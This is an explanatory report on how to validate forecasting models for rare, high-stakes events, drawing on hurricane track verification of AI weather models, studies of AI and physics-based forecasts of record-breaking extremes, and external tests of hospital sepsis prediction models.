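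A second check is therefore worth more if it uses a different method. Two people who check the same spreadsheet can both accept a false assumption behind it, and two language models may share errors from similar training data. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team estimate the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real. They also praise the black-hole study that Mangano co-wrote for using several arguments. The first is that tiny black holes should evaporate. The second is that any that did not evaporate would probably keep an electric charge, so their effects would already be visible in nature. The third is that, if both of those arguments were wrong, dangerous black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. An error in one argument would not necessarily undermine the others.

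### What can stand in for outcomes?

When a disaster is too rare to count, analysts look for something related that they can observe. Near misses are the most familiar example. A plant with 30 near misses in a decade can estimate their rate fairly well, but to get an accident rate it must multiply by the chance that a near miss becomes an accident, which is usually unknown. The method also assumes that near misses and accidents have the same causes. Zhao and colleagues reject safety claims based on a fall in how often human drivers take over from self-driving cars. Engineers may have fixed the common causes of takeovers but not the rare causes of fatal crashes. Staff may also have stopped reporting some incidents, which would also lower the recorded rate.

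A precursor event is the beginning of a possible accident, such as a reactor leak followed by the failure of one of two emergency pumps. Analysts take what happened as given and calculate the chance that it would have led to an accident. If the second pump had a 1 in 100 chance of failing too, they count the event as a hundredth of an accident, then add up such fractions across many plants to estimate the accident rate. This uses more of the available information than counting accidents, but it relies on the same event trees as the original analysis, so it will miss the same accident sequences. The 1 in 100 is also too low if a single cause can make both pumps fail.

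Researchers can test a model directly against records of smaller disasters. A flood model that gives the height of a once-in-10,000-years flood also gives the height of a once-in-ten-years flood, and 50 years of records can show whether the ten-year figure is about right. A model that fails this test should not be trusted to predict larger floods. Passing is less conclusive than failing, because a pass supports the extreme figure only if large and small floods arise in the same way.

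Engineers can easily run thousands of tests on components, but to draw conclusions about the whole system, they need a model of how the components interact. Littlewood and Strigini note that this model often comes from the design, so it leaves out design mistakes. The tests must also resemble real use. Engineers can add a margin by testing a steel beam under twice the expected load, because a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five. Software lacks this continuity, so it can handle a million difficult inputs and still fail on one that looks easy.

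Physical theory can sometimes set a limit without any tests. For colliders, physicists point out that cosmic rays have struck the Moon and stars for billions of years without destroying them, often with more energy than any human machine can produce. This argument replaces a few years of collider data with an enormous natural record, but it assumes that natural collisions are equivalent to those in a collider in every way that matters, which is not quite true. Anything a cosmic ray creates on the Moon would be moving very fast, whereas a collider could create something slow enough to stay and do damage. The Brookhaven study needed many of its 30 steps to deal with that difference.

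Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but often less than people expect. Littlewood and Strigini considered software that came from a company with a good record and had passed a long test. Both facts together should make an assessor more confident than either alone, but not dramatically more, and not enough to support the most extreme claims.

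## How do weather services test AI models before relying on them?

The US National Hurricane Center, part of the National Weather Service, predicts the path and strength of tropical storms and hurricanes in the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. It issues a new forecast every six hours, looking up to five days ahead, and soon learns how wrong each one was. Its forecasters see hundreds of outcomes each season, while a dam engineer may wait a lifetime for one. In 2025 the center began using AI models in its daily work and scored them alongside its other models.

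### How the Center scores a model

Staff at the National Hurricane Center and outside partners tested AI tools before anyone used them for operational decisions, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026). Google DeepMind developed one of the tools in partnership with the Center. As forecasters gained experience during the 2025 season, they began to treat the AI output as one source of guidance among many.

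After the season, the Center compares its forecasts with the "best track", a reconstruction of where each storm went and how strong it was. Analysts deliberately smooth this track, so it can be 5 to 10 miles (8 to 16 km) from a position that forecasters knew accurately at the time (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, *Forecast Verification Report*, 30 March 2026). That difference matters little for a three-day forecast, which is typically off by about 150 km.

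The Center compares models only on the same set of forecasts, because a model that ran only during storms that were easy to forecast would otherwise look better than it is. A model also has to be available at least two-thirds of the time. DeepMind's model missed the start of the 2025 season, so the comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms.

The Center also scores models on what forecasters could have used at the time. The main American physics-based model takes so long to run that its noon forecast arrives about an hour after the Center has published its own. The Center therefore takes the model's previous run, shifts it to match the storm's current position, and scores the result, which may be less accurate than the noon forecast.

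The Center then calculates each forecast's skill against a simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

The baseline for a storm's path is CLIPER5, a simple statistical model that uses the storm's motion and the behaviour of past storms, but not the current state of the atmosphere. In the 2025 Atlantic comparison, CLIPER5's two-day forecasts were off by 354 km on average and the official forecasts by 91 km. The official forecasts' skill was therefore 100 × (354 − 91)/354, or 74%.

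Dividing by the baseline error partly adjusts for how hard a season was to forecast. In 2025, three Atlantic hurricanes reached Category 5, the top of the scale, and the average error in official five-day forecasts of wind speed was 50% larger than in the previous five years. The baseline's error grew by 90%, so skill rose from 32% to 46% despite the larger forecast errors.

The baseline measures forecast difficulty imperfectly. From 1990 to 2009, its errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variance in official track errors one day ahead, but only 23% at five days. Cangialosi and colleagues consider it less useful for judging performance on a single storm.

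### DeepMind's first season

The table gives the average track errors in the 2025 Atlantic comparison, converted to kilometres, with the skill that follows from them.

| Days ahead | Forecasts compared | Baseline error | Official error | DeepMind error | Official skill | DeepMind skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 164 km | 58 km | 49 km | 65% | 70% |
| 2 | 135 | 354 km | 91 km | 77 km | 74% | 78% |
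| 3 | 103 | 544 km | 151 km | 123 km | 72% | 77% |
| 4 | 78 | 699 km | 211 km | 207 km | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 59 | 794 km | 312 km | 321 km | 61% | 60% |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind's model "slightly outperformed" the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead. "Slightly" fits the skill scores, which differ by about five percentage points. But DeepMind's errors were 15% to 18% smaller from one to three days ahead, which could matter to a town near the edge of the danger zone. In the eastern Pacific, its advantage was largest at long range, with errors 27% smaller at four days and 22% at five.

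DeepMind's model did less well on wind speed, where it was about level with the official forecast in the Atlantic and worse at every forecast range in the eastern Pacific. Forecasters also did better than the models available in real time at detecting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots (56 km/h) in a day. Such strengthening is especially dangerous near land, because people may have prepared for a much weaker storm.

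Hogsett nevertheless said that the official forecast is the most skilful and consistent, "surpassing any individual model forecast". For storm tracks, this was not true in 2025, according to the Center's figures. The statement fits the three seasons from 2023 to 2025 better, when the official forecast was about as good as the best blends of models and better than the best single model. But that comparison excludes DeepMind's model, which had run for only one season. The official forecast is also not fully independent of DeepMind's model, because forecasters could see the model's output before they issued the forecast.

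The statement is easier to defend on consistency. Model forecasts can shift every six hours, while forecasters prefer to adjust theirs gradually in case a shift turns out to be temporary. The Center accepts some loss of accuracy in exchange, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that keeps moving. Track error does not measure this benefit, so a service that ranked forecasts by error alone would undervalue consistency.

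The 59 five-day forecasts also amount to fewer than 59 independent tests, because they came from a handful of storms, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors. One storm can change a model's results for the whole season. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica, raised the main American model's Atlantic track errors for 2025 by roughly 20% to 30% in forecasts four to seven days ahead. The AI models did well on Melissa, but Hogsett warned against judging a tool by one success or failure.

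Developers' claims also need a stated baseline. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) promises up to "an extra day of warning". The 2025 Atlantic figures support this when compared with the European weather centre's physics-based model. DeepMind's error three days ahead was 123 km, about the same as the European model's error two days ahead, 121 km. Compared with the official forecast, which is the one the public receives, the gain was only about nine hours.

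### The 2026 season

DeepMind's lead over the official track forecast grew in 2026. Its five-day track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's, according to preliminary figures up to 6 September compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, and reported by Local 10. The two were equally accurate on wind speed, and a blend that corrects each model's known biases was more accurate than either.

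Hurricane Lowell, which sideswiped Hawaii in September, shows why consistency matters. DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error, but its forecasts kept shifting. Franklin thought the official forecast settled on the right track sooner.

In October, the AI models did much better than the physics-based ones on Hurricane Isaias, which hit the Florida Panhandle. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The main European and American physics-based ensembles put landfall too far west and at least a day too late, an error that could leave people on the road when the storm arrives. However, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the Center's blended forecast predicted Isaias's strength better than DeepMind's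 model did.

The Atlantic had ten named storms in 2026, and only Isaias became a hurricane (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026). The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes (Commander, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, 2026). The combined scores for 2026 therefore mostly reflect Pacific storms, and a service that protects the Gulf coast should give them less weight than the total number of storms suggests.

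### Good on path, bad on strength

The European centre also has an AI model, which had smaller track errors than the official forecast in 2025. But its wind speed forecasts had no skill, meaning they were no more accurate than those from CLIPER5's counterpart for storm strength. A service that tested only the track would have approved a model that could lead forecasters to warn the right town about a much weaker storm than the one approaching.

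Local 10 attributes much of the failure to the training data. The model learned from a reconstruction of past weather that is too coarse to capture a hurricane's strongest winds, and it was trained to keep average errors small. As a result, its forecasts usually weakened hurricanes too quickly. DeepMind avoided the problem by adding historical records of hurricane strength to its training data.

In August 2026 the European centre introduced a correction that had cut the error in wind speed to a third of its previous size in a backtest on the 2025 season. But it applied only to the model's single forecast. Hurricane forecasters rely more on an ensemble, a set of slightly different runs that show a range of possible outcomes, and the centre was still testing the correction for the ensemble.

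### What happens when the weather breaks records?

AI models might be expected to do worst on unprecedented events, because they have to extrapolate, but seasonal averages contain few of these events. The test of three recent disasters described earlier was too small to show whether they do. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues collected a far larger sample in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (*Science Advances*, April 2026).

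One study divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, it found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind between 1979 and 2017 in ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather that most AI models learn from. Any later value beyond those limits counted as a record. A mild January day could therefore set a heat record, and one heatwave could set thousands in neighbouring cells. The year 2020 produced 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

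The researchers then compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the European centre's high-resolution physics-based model. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models did better on wind. But HRES beat every AI model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost all lead times, with the widest gap in the first few days of the forecast. The pattern was the same in 2018.

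The AI models' errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. The models forecast heat records too cool and cold records too warm, as though they could not go far beyond the extremes in their training data. HRES had much less of this bias, and its errors on cold records barely changed with the margin. The AI models' growing error is the most worrying result for anyone issuing warnings, because it makes the forecasts least accurate for the most unusual events.

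Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the AI models tend to make errors on the same events, perhaps because they were trained on the same data. Their direct evidence is that the models' yes-or-no forecasts of records are correlated. But any two forecasts that follow the real weather will be correlated, even if their errors are unrelated. The better evidence is that all three models underestimated records. Agreement between them is therefore little reassurance that a forecast is right.

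### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on days when an extreme event occurred can favor forecasters who always exaggerate, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose the record for a town is 40°C, and tomorrow has a 10% chance of reaching 42°C and a 90% chance of reaching 34°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 34.8°C. If the record is broken, that forecast will be 7.2 degrees too low. A forecaster who predicts 42°C every day will be exactly right in that case and 8 degrees too high otherwise, but will get the better score if only record-breaking days are counted.

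HRES could have benefited from this. An AI model trained to minimise squared error tends to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, which can easily include a record.

Zhang and colleagues tried to address the problem in several ways. They reported errors for all weather as well as for records, and found no sign that any model exaggerated overall. They also shifted each model's forecasts up and down so that it predicted more or fewer records, and measured how many of its predicted records were real and how many real records it predicted. HRES still did better. Finally, they chose cases by the forecasts instead of the outcomes, using only those in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast predicted a record. HRES did better again, but this check leaves out every false alarm that HRES raised alone, so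 it cannot fully resolve the objection.

In October, Zhang co-wrote a follow-up that casts some doubt on the first study's conclusion. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer AI model, Aurora, on records set in 2022. The table converts the paper's rates for heat records into numbers per 1,000 records that occurred, combining forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

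| Model | Records predicted | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 531 | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast | 301 | 699 | 298 |
| Aurora | 268 | 732 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather | 184 | 816 | 182 |

HRES predicted about twice as many of the real records as Aurora but raised nearly nine times as many false alarms. When Biegert and colleagues scored only the records that occurred, HRES generally came first. When they used a score that also counts false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than all the AI models at longer ranges. But that score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, and it favours models trained to minimise squared error.

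The better choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. HRES correctly predicts 263 more records than Aurora but raises 878 more false alarms, or about 3.3 for each extra record predicted. HRES is the better of the two if missing a deadly heatwave is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but Aurora may be better if each alarm closes schools and factories.

A service might not have to choose, however. Biegert and colleagues found that the models contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, apart from Pangu-Weather, which had less. Most of the difference was in calibration. If so, a service could issue a heat warning when Aurora's forecast came within a degree or two of the record, which would catch more events but cause more false alarms. An earlier study, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), adjusted the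 forecasts statistically before scoring them and found that GraphCast and Fuxi were the most informative in most settings, even for records. This conflicts with the first study, in which HRES kept its advantage when the researchers shifted the forecasts. The disagreement is unresolved because the studies used different scores, and the two on records also covered different years.

### Do newer models still fail on extremes?

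The AI models in the April study each produced a single forecast. Newer models produce ensembles, in which the share of runs that contain an event gives its probability. Zhang and colleagues expected the newer models to have similar trouble with record-breaking weather because they are trained on the same historical data.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested two of Google DeepMind's ensemble models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, against the European centre's physics-based ensemble on the heat of 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every run in the physics-based ensemble, so a forecaster with only those runs would have had no sign that such temperatures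 were possible. For WeatherNext 2, the share was 9% to 17%.

In the July 2022 heatwave, for example, London broke its temperature record. Even 12 hours ahead, every run of the physics-based ensemble was too cool, while GenCast gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred. In Brussels, the AI models' early forecasts were too hot, but later forecasts corrected the error.

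Weather services rarely use raw output, so Wessel and colleagues also applied a standard statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble. The corrected ensemble missed about as few records as the AI models, but it overestimated how often records would happen, and its Brier score improved by only 14%. Comparing AI with raw output therefore exaggerates its practical advantage, although some advantage remains.

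*Beyond the record* (2026) also tested AI ensembles on very extreme weather, and its findings challenge the claim that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes. GraphCast had already predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rain well, possibly because its training data included similar weather from other regions.

These results don't show that AI models can extrapolate without limit. Many of the tests define records using the years up to 2017, but some of the models were also trained on later years, so some of the "unprecedented" weather may have been within the range of their training data. Wessel and colleagues tested only temperature in one year, and they consider it an open question whether AI models can forecast hurricanes or extreme rain beyond the historical record. An experiment cited by Zhang and colleagues also gives reason for caution, because the AI model FourCastNet did substantially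 better on tropical cyclones when its training data included very strong ones.

### Which record of the weather is right?

Even after the forecast period has passed, what the weather actually was can be uncertain. Most of these studies score forecasts against an estimate of the weather at every point on the globe rather than against thermometer readings. A physics-based model produces this estimate from the available observations. Wessel and colleagues compared two such estimates for 2022, ERA5 and the one that the European centre uses to start its forecasts. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records and the other 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both.

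The choice of reference data affected which model scored best. When Wessel and colleagues treated the European centre's starting estimate as the truth, the AI ensembles clearly beat the physics-based one, but the AI models had also trained on that estimate. With ERA5 as the truth, the results were mixed, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some times of day.

To help settle this, the researchers compared the forecasts with readings from 5,778 weather stations. The AI models did better again, but by a smaller margin. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better at 72 hours and 19% better at 84. But about half of the station records were hotter than every run of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based one. This is probably partly because a forecast for a cell about 28 km across smooths out local temperature peaks. People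 live and work in those hotter spots, so a city planning for heat should test a model against its own thermometers.

### Scores go out of date

The Center's seasonal report is a good example for other fields, but it takes months to produce, and AI developers can update a model in weeks. In September 2025, Google changed how its model tracks hurricanes, so the model's score for that season combines results from two versions. In 2026, Google expanded the ensemble from 50 runs to as many as 1,000. Its newer system, described in *WeatherNext 3*, also uses recent satellite data and learns from station observations. These additional data sources may remove some weaknesses of older models and could introduce others.

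The National Hurricane Center sizes the cone on its hurricane maps using errors in its official forecasts from the previous five years. It draws each circle in the cone large enough to contain two-thirds of the errors in forecasts made that far ahead. No current AI hurricane model has a five-year record of its own.

Rerunning a new version of an AI model on old storms is the quickest way to build its track record. But DeepMind's model is trained on an archive of past hurricane tracks, so a rerun is a fair test only on storms that the developer left out of the training data. Before replacing one version with another, a weather service can ask the developer for a list of those storms, and can run both versions side by side until enough new storms have passed. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend running physics-based and AI models in parallel. That lets forecasters compare forecasts from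 models with different kinds of error, and leaves them a fallback if an update goes wrong.

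## Does a forecast that worked in one hospital work in another?

Developers usually build a medical forecasting model from the records of a few hospitals, then sell it to many others. Before relying on the model, a hospital needs external validation, which is a test on data from people, places or periods not used to build it. Sepsis models are a good example because hospitals use them widely and researchers have tested some of them repeatedly. The best known come from Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to about 40% of the US inpatient market.

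### Epic's first model

In 2018, Epic released its first sepsis model, which it had developed with data from three health care organisations. The model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updated it several times an hour. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had tested it properly.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their hospital. They counted only the scores from before each patient met their definition of sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Guessing would give 0.5.

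Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the threshold Michigan used for alerts, the model missed 67% of these cases, yet it flagged 18% of all stays. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis, and staff were already treating most of those. Only 183 flagged patients, or one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly.

In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health policy institute (IHPI), Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says Epic's calculation was not wrong. Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis differently. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Its test therefore measured how well the model predicted the cases that clinicians recognised, and left out those they missed.

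### Do Epic's other tools match its figures?

Patel, Crusco and colleagues at Northwell Health in New York searched for every external validation of Epic's tools published between January 2018 and August 2025. Their review, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026), covers 22 studies with more than 2.3 million patients. The table compares the pooled results with Epic's figures.

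| What the tool predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in external tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (first model) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death within a year | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

On average, the deterioration tool did about as well as Epic had reported, so a vendor's figures are not always too high. But performance varied widely between hospitals. The sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72, still below the range Epic reported. Chance explains almost none of this variation, because each result came from tens of thousands of patients.

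The sepsis average comes from only three studies. One supplied nine of the eleven results, and the other two covered overlapping periods at Michigan, so the average probably counts some patients twice. An Epic spokesperson, quoted in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, objected that most of the 22 studies tested first-generation models. The objection is fair for what Epic sells now, but more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first sepsis model in August 2025.

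### The new model in four health systems

Epic released a second sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past records before they switch it on. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, using the scores it produced in real time after launch. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases there.

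| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right. The new model also beat the old one at every site.

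The same score can mean different things at different hospitals. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch even 60% of its cases, so it would have missed more of them if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37.

The last row of the table matters as much as the AUROC. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before the model gave a usable score. A hospital still has to treat those patients, and if they count as misses, the share of cases caught falls from 60% to 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

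Staff may also see more false alarms than the table suggests, because it counts each patient once while the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues also judged each high score separately, and found that staff would have had to assess or silence 21 to 35 of them for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

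### Why do the results differ?

A model's performance varies between hospitals partly because their patients differ. The new model did best at Emory and MetroHealth, where most sepsis began in the emergency department. At Michigan and Oregon, which treat more complicated cases, most sepsis began later in the stay. Similarly, an earlier study in nine hospitals found that the first model performed worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to recognise in people who are already very sick.

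The result also depends on which patients the researchers include. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's new model on 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. The overall AUROC was 0.89. But 68% of the visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted, and few of them had sepsis, so they were easy to rank as low risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. The lower figure is therefore more relevant to a hospital that wants the model for its wards.

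This probably also explains part of the difference among Wong and colleagues' four sites. The typical visit lasted about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth but nearly a day at Michigan, which suggests that Emory and MetroHealth had a larger share of easy cases.

Base rates also differ between hospitals. The AUROC was higher at MetroHealth than in Oregon, but a smaller share of MetroHealth's flagged patients had sepsis because sepsis was rarer there. If sepsis had been as common there as in Oregon, about half of the flagged patients would have had it, instead of a fifth.

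The third reason is that doctors have no single test for sepsis, so researchers use rules to find cases in the records. Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions to the same patients and the same scores:

| Definition | Main purpose | Cases found | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

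More than twice as many cases met one definition as met another. A hospital that compares two vendors' AUROCs without checking how each vendor defined a case could choose the worse model.

### Sepsis Watch moves from Duke to Ohio

Some models work well elsewhere without local tuning. Duke University trained Sepsis Watch on its patients from 2014 and 2015 and began using it in 2018. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The model's AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96, in line with its results at Duke.

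According to an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, 16% to 24% of the alarms would have been correct at thresholds that caught 60% of cases. Epic's new model performed similarly, but the two tests used different patients and definitions, so their results are not directly comparable.

The test is good evidence that a model can still work several years later in another state and a different type of hospital. But some of the researchers were from Duke, where the model was developed, and the test used old records. It covered only the first 36 hours after patients arrived in an emergency department, when sepsis seems to be easier to predict. The researchers' definition of sepsis required a blood culture order, which doctors usually place only after suspecting an infection, so the test left out patients whose infections nobody suspected.

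### Does the model only know what the doctors know?

A model can score well by detecting signs that clinicians already suspect sepsis. If a doctor orders antibiotics at noon and the patient meets the definition of sepsis at 1:00, a model that raises its risk estimate at 12:15 because of the order will get credit for predicting the illness, even though the doctor learns nothing from it. This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the answer reaches the model and makes it look better than it is.

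Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect on Epic's first model, which used antibiotics as one of its inputs. They studied 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. In 85% of those with sepsis, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used to assess possible sepsis) before the patient met the definition of sepsis. They then scored the model three times, with progressively earlier cut-offs.

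| Scores counted | AUROC | Cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the strictest cut-off, the model was no better at identifying patients with sepsis than picking patients at random, which would have been right about 5% of the time.

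Leakage does not explain the whole drop. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used no orders as inputs, and its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 with the same change of cut-off. Earlier prediction is harder for any model because there is less information about the patient.

The scoring method may also have lowered both models' results, because it used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. A patient treated after three hours had much less time to reach a high score than one who stayed a week without needing treatment. This could be why the Epic model's AUROC fell slightly below 0.5.

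The new model seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 at each site. Dutta and colleagues also found little change when they counted only scores from before antibiotics or blood cultures, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test. Dutta and colleagues still concluded that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result.

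Even an alarm that comes before the formal onset of sepsis may be too late to help. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose to start seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. In Dutta and colleagues' test, at a threshold that balanced misses and false alarms, the typical correct alarm came only 3.4 hours before that point. Eight cases are not many, and clinicians may suspect sepsis more readily in a survey than on a busy ward. Still, a hospital should measure how far ahead of the treatment decision its alarms come, not only how far ahead of the diagnosis.

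### When an alert changes the outcome

A sepsis alert is meant to change what happens to the patient, which makes the model harder to score once people act on it. Hurricane forecasts don't have this problem because they don't change the storm's course.

A model can score worse when staff act on its alerts, even if it predicts just as well as before. Suppose 100 patients will develop sepsis unless somebody intervenes, and a model flags 60 of them along with 240 other patients. If nobody sees the alerts, the model will have caught 60% of the recorded cases, and 20% of its alerts will have been correct. Now suppose staff respond to the alerts, and early treatment keeps 20 of the 60 from ever meeting the definition of sepsis. The records will then contain 80 cases, of which the model caught 40, or 50%, and only 13% of its alerts will appear correct.

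Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis required a culture, antibiotics and signs of organ dysfunction. Suppose a patient's kidneys are failing for a reason other than sepsis, and an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics as a precaution. The patient may then be counted as a sepsis case, and the false alarm as a correct one.

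Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but point out that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new model's launch and that all four sites had already been using the old model's alerts. This is only partly reassuring, because alerts could have prevented some cases and created others, leaving the rate unchanged. The comparison between the two models was also uneven, because staff saw the new model's alerts while the old model ran in the background. Their responses could therefore raise or lower only the new model's measured performance.

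*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) shows why it is worth measuring both accuracy and patient outcomes after launch. At two children's emergency departments, the model was less accurate than its vendor had reported. Yet after the alerts began, children with sepsis received their first intravenous fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average, and antibiotics perhaps 10 minutes sooner. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6% to 4%, but this could have been chance.

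Such before-and-after comparisons can mislead, because staff who are looking harder for sepsis will also find milder cases. This lowers the death rate among recorded cases even if no lives are saved. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggested Epic's first model might have improved patients' outcomes, and it may have this problem. It reported that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after alerts began. A randomised trial, in which chance decides whose alerts reach the staff, would avoid the problem if it compared deaths among all patients in each group.

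### What can a silent trial show?

Dutta and colleagues tested Epic's new model in a silent trial, in which a model runs on live patient data but the staff treating the patients do not see its output. For five and a half months, the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, and the system stored the scores. The researchers had tuned the model on records from the previous year, so its training data included none of the test visits.

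A silent trial prevents alerts from changing the outcomes they predict. It is also more realistic than a test on old records, which may include results that were not available at the time. It can show whether the data arrive soon enough, how many alerts staff would receive, and how early the alerts would come. At the threshold of 9, which best balanced misses and false alarms, the model would have flagged 21% of all visits at Mass General Brigham, and about one in nine of its alarms would have been correct. The hospitals could learn this from a silent trial before staff received any alerts.

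A silent trial can also help a hospital choose its threshold. Valan and colleagues recommend that front-line clinicians check whether the patients the model flags are worth reviewing.

A silent trial, in which staff don't see the model's alerts, cannot show whether they would respond to them or whether patients would benefit, as Dutta and colleagues say of their own results. It also doesn't prevent data leakage, because doctors still order tests and treatment during the trial, and the model can still use those orders. Researchers therefore have to apply an earlier cut-off, as Kamran and colleagues did. Alerts from an older model already in use can also change the outcomes.

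The best time for a silent trial is before a hospital depends on a model. Wong and colleagues thought the ideal test would have been to run Epic's two models silently side by side, but the hospitals already relied on alerts for patient care and could not turn them off. Patel and colleagues recommend a silent run as the minimum before any hospital uses one of these tools.

### How many hospitals check their models?

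Two sources based on the same national survey seem to conflict on how many US hospitals evaluate their predictive models. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) describes a *Health Affairs* study which found that 61% of US hospitals using predictive models in 2023 had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. A federal data brief, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), puts the figures for the same year at 80% and 73%.

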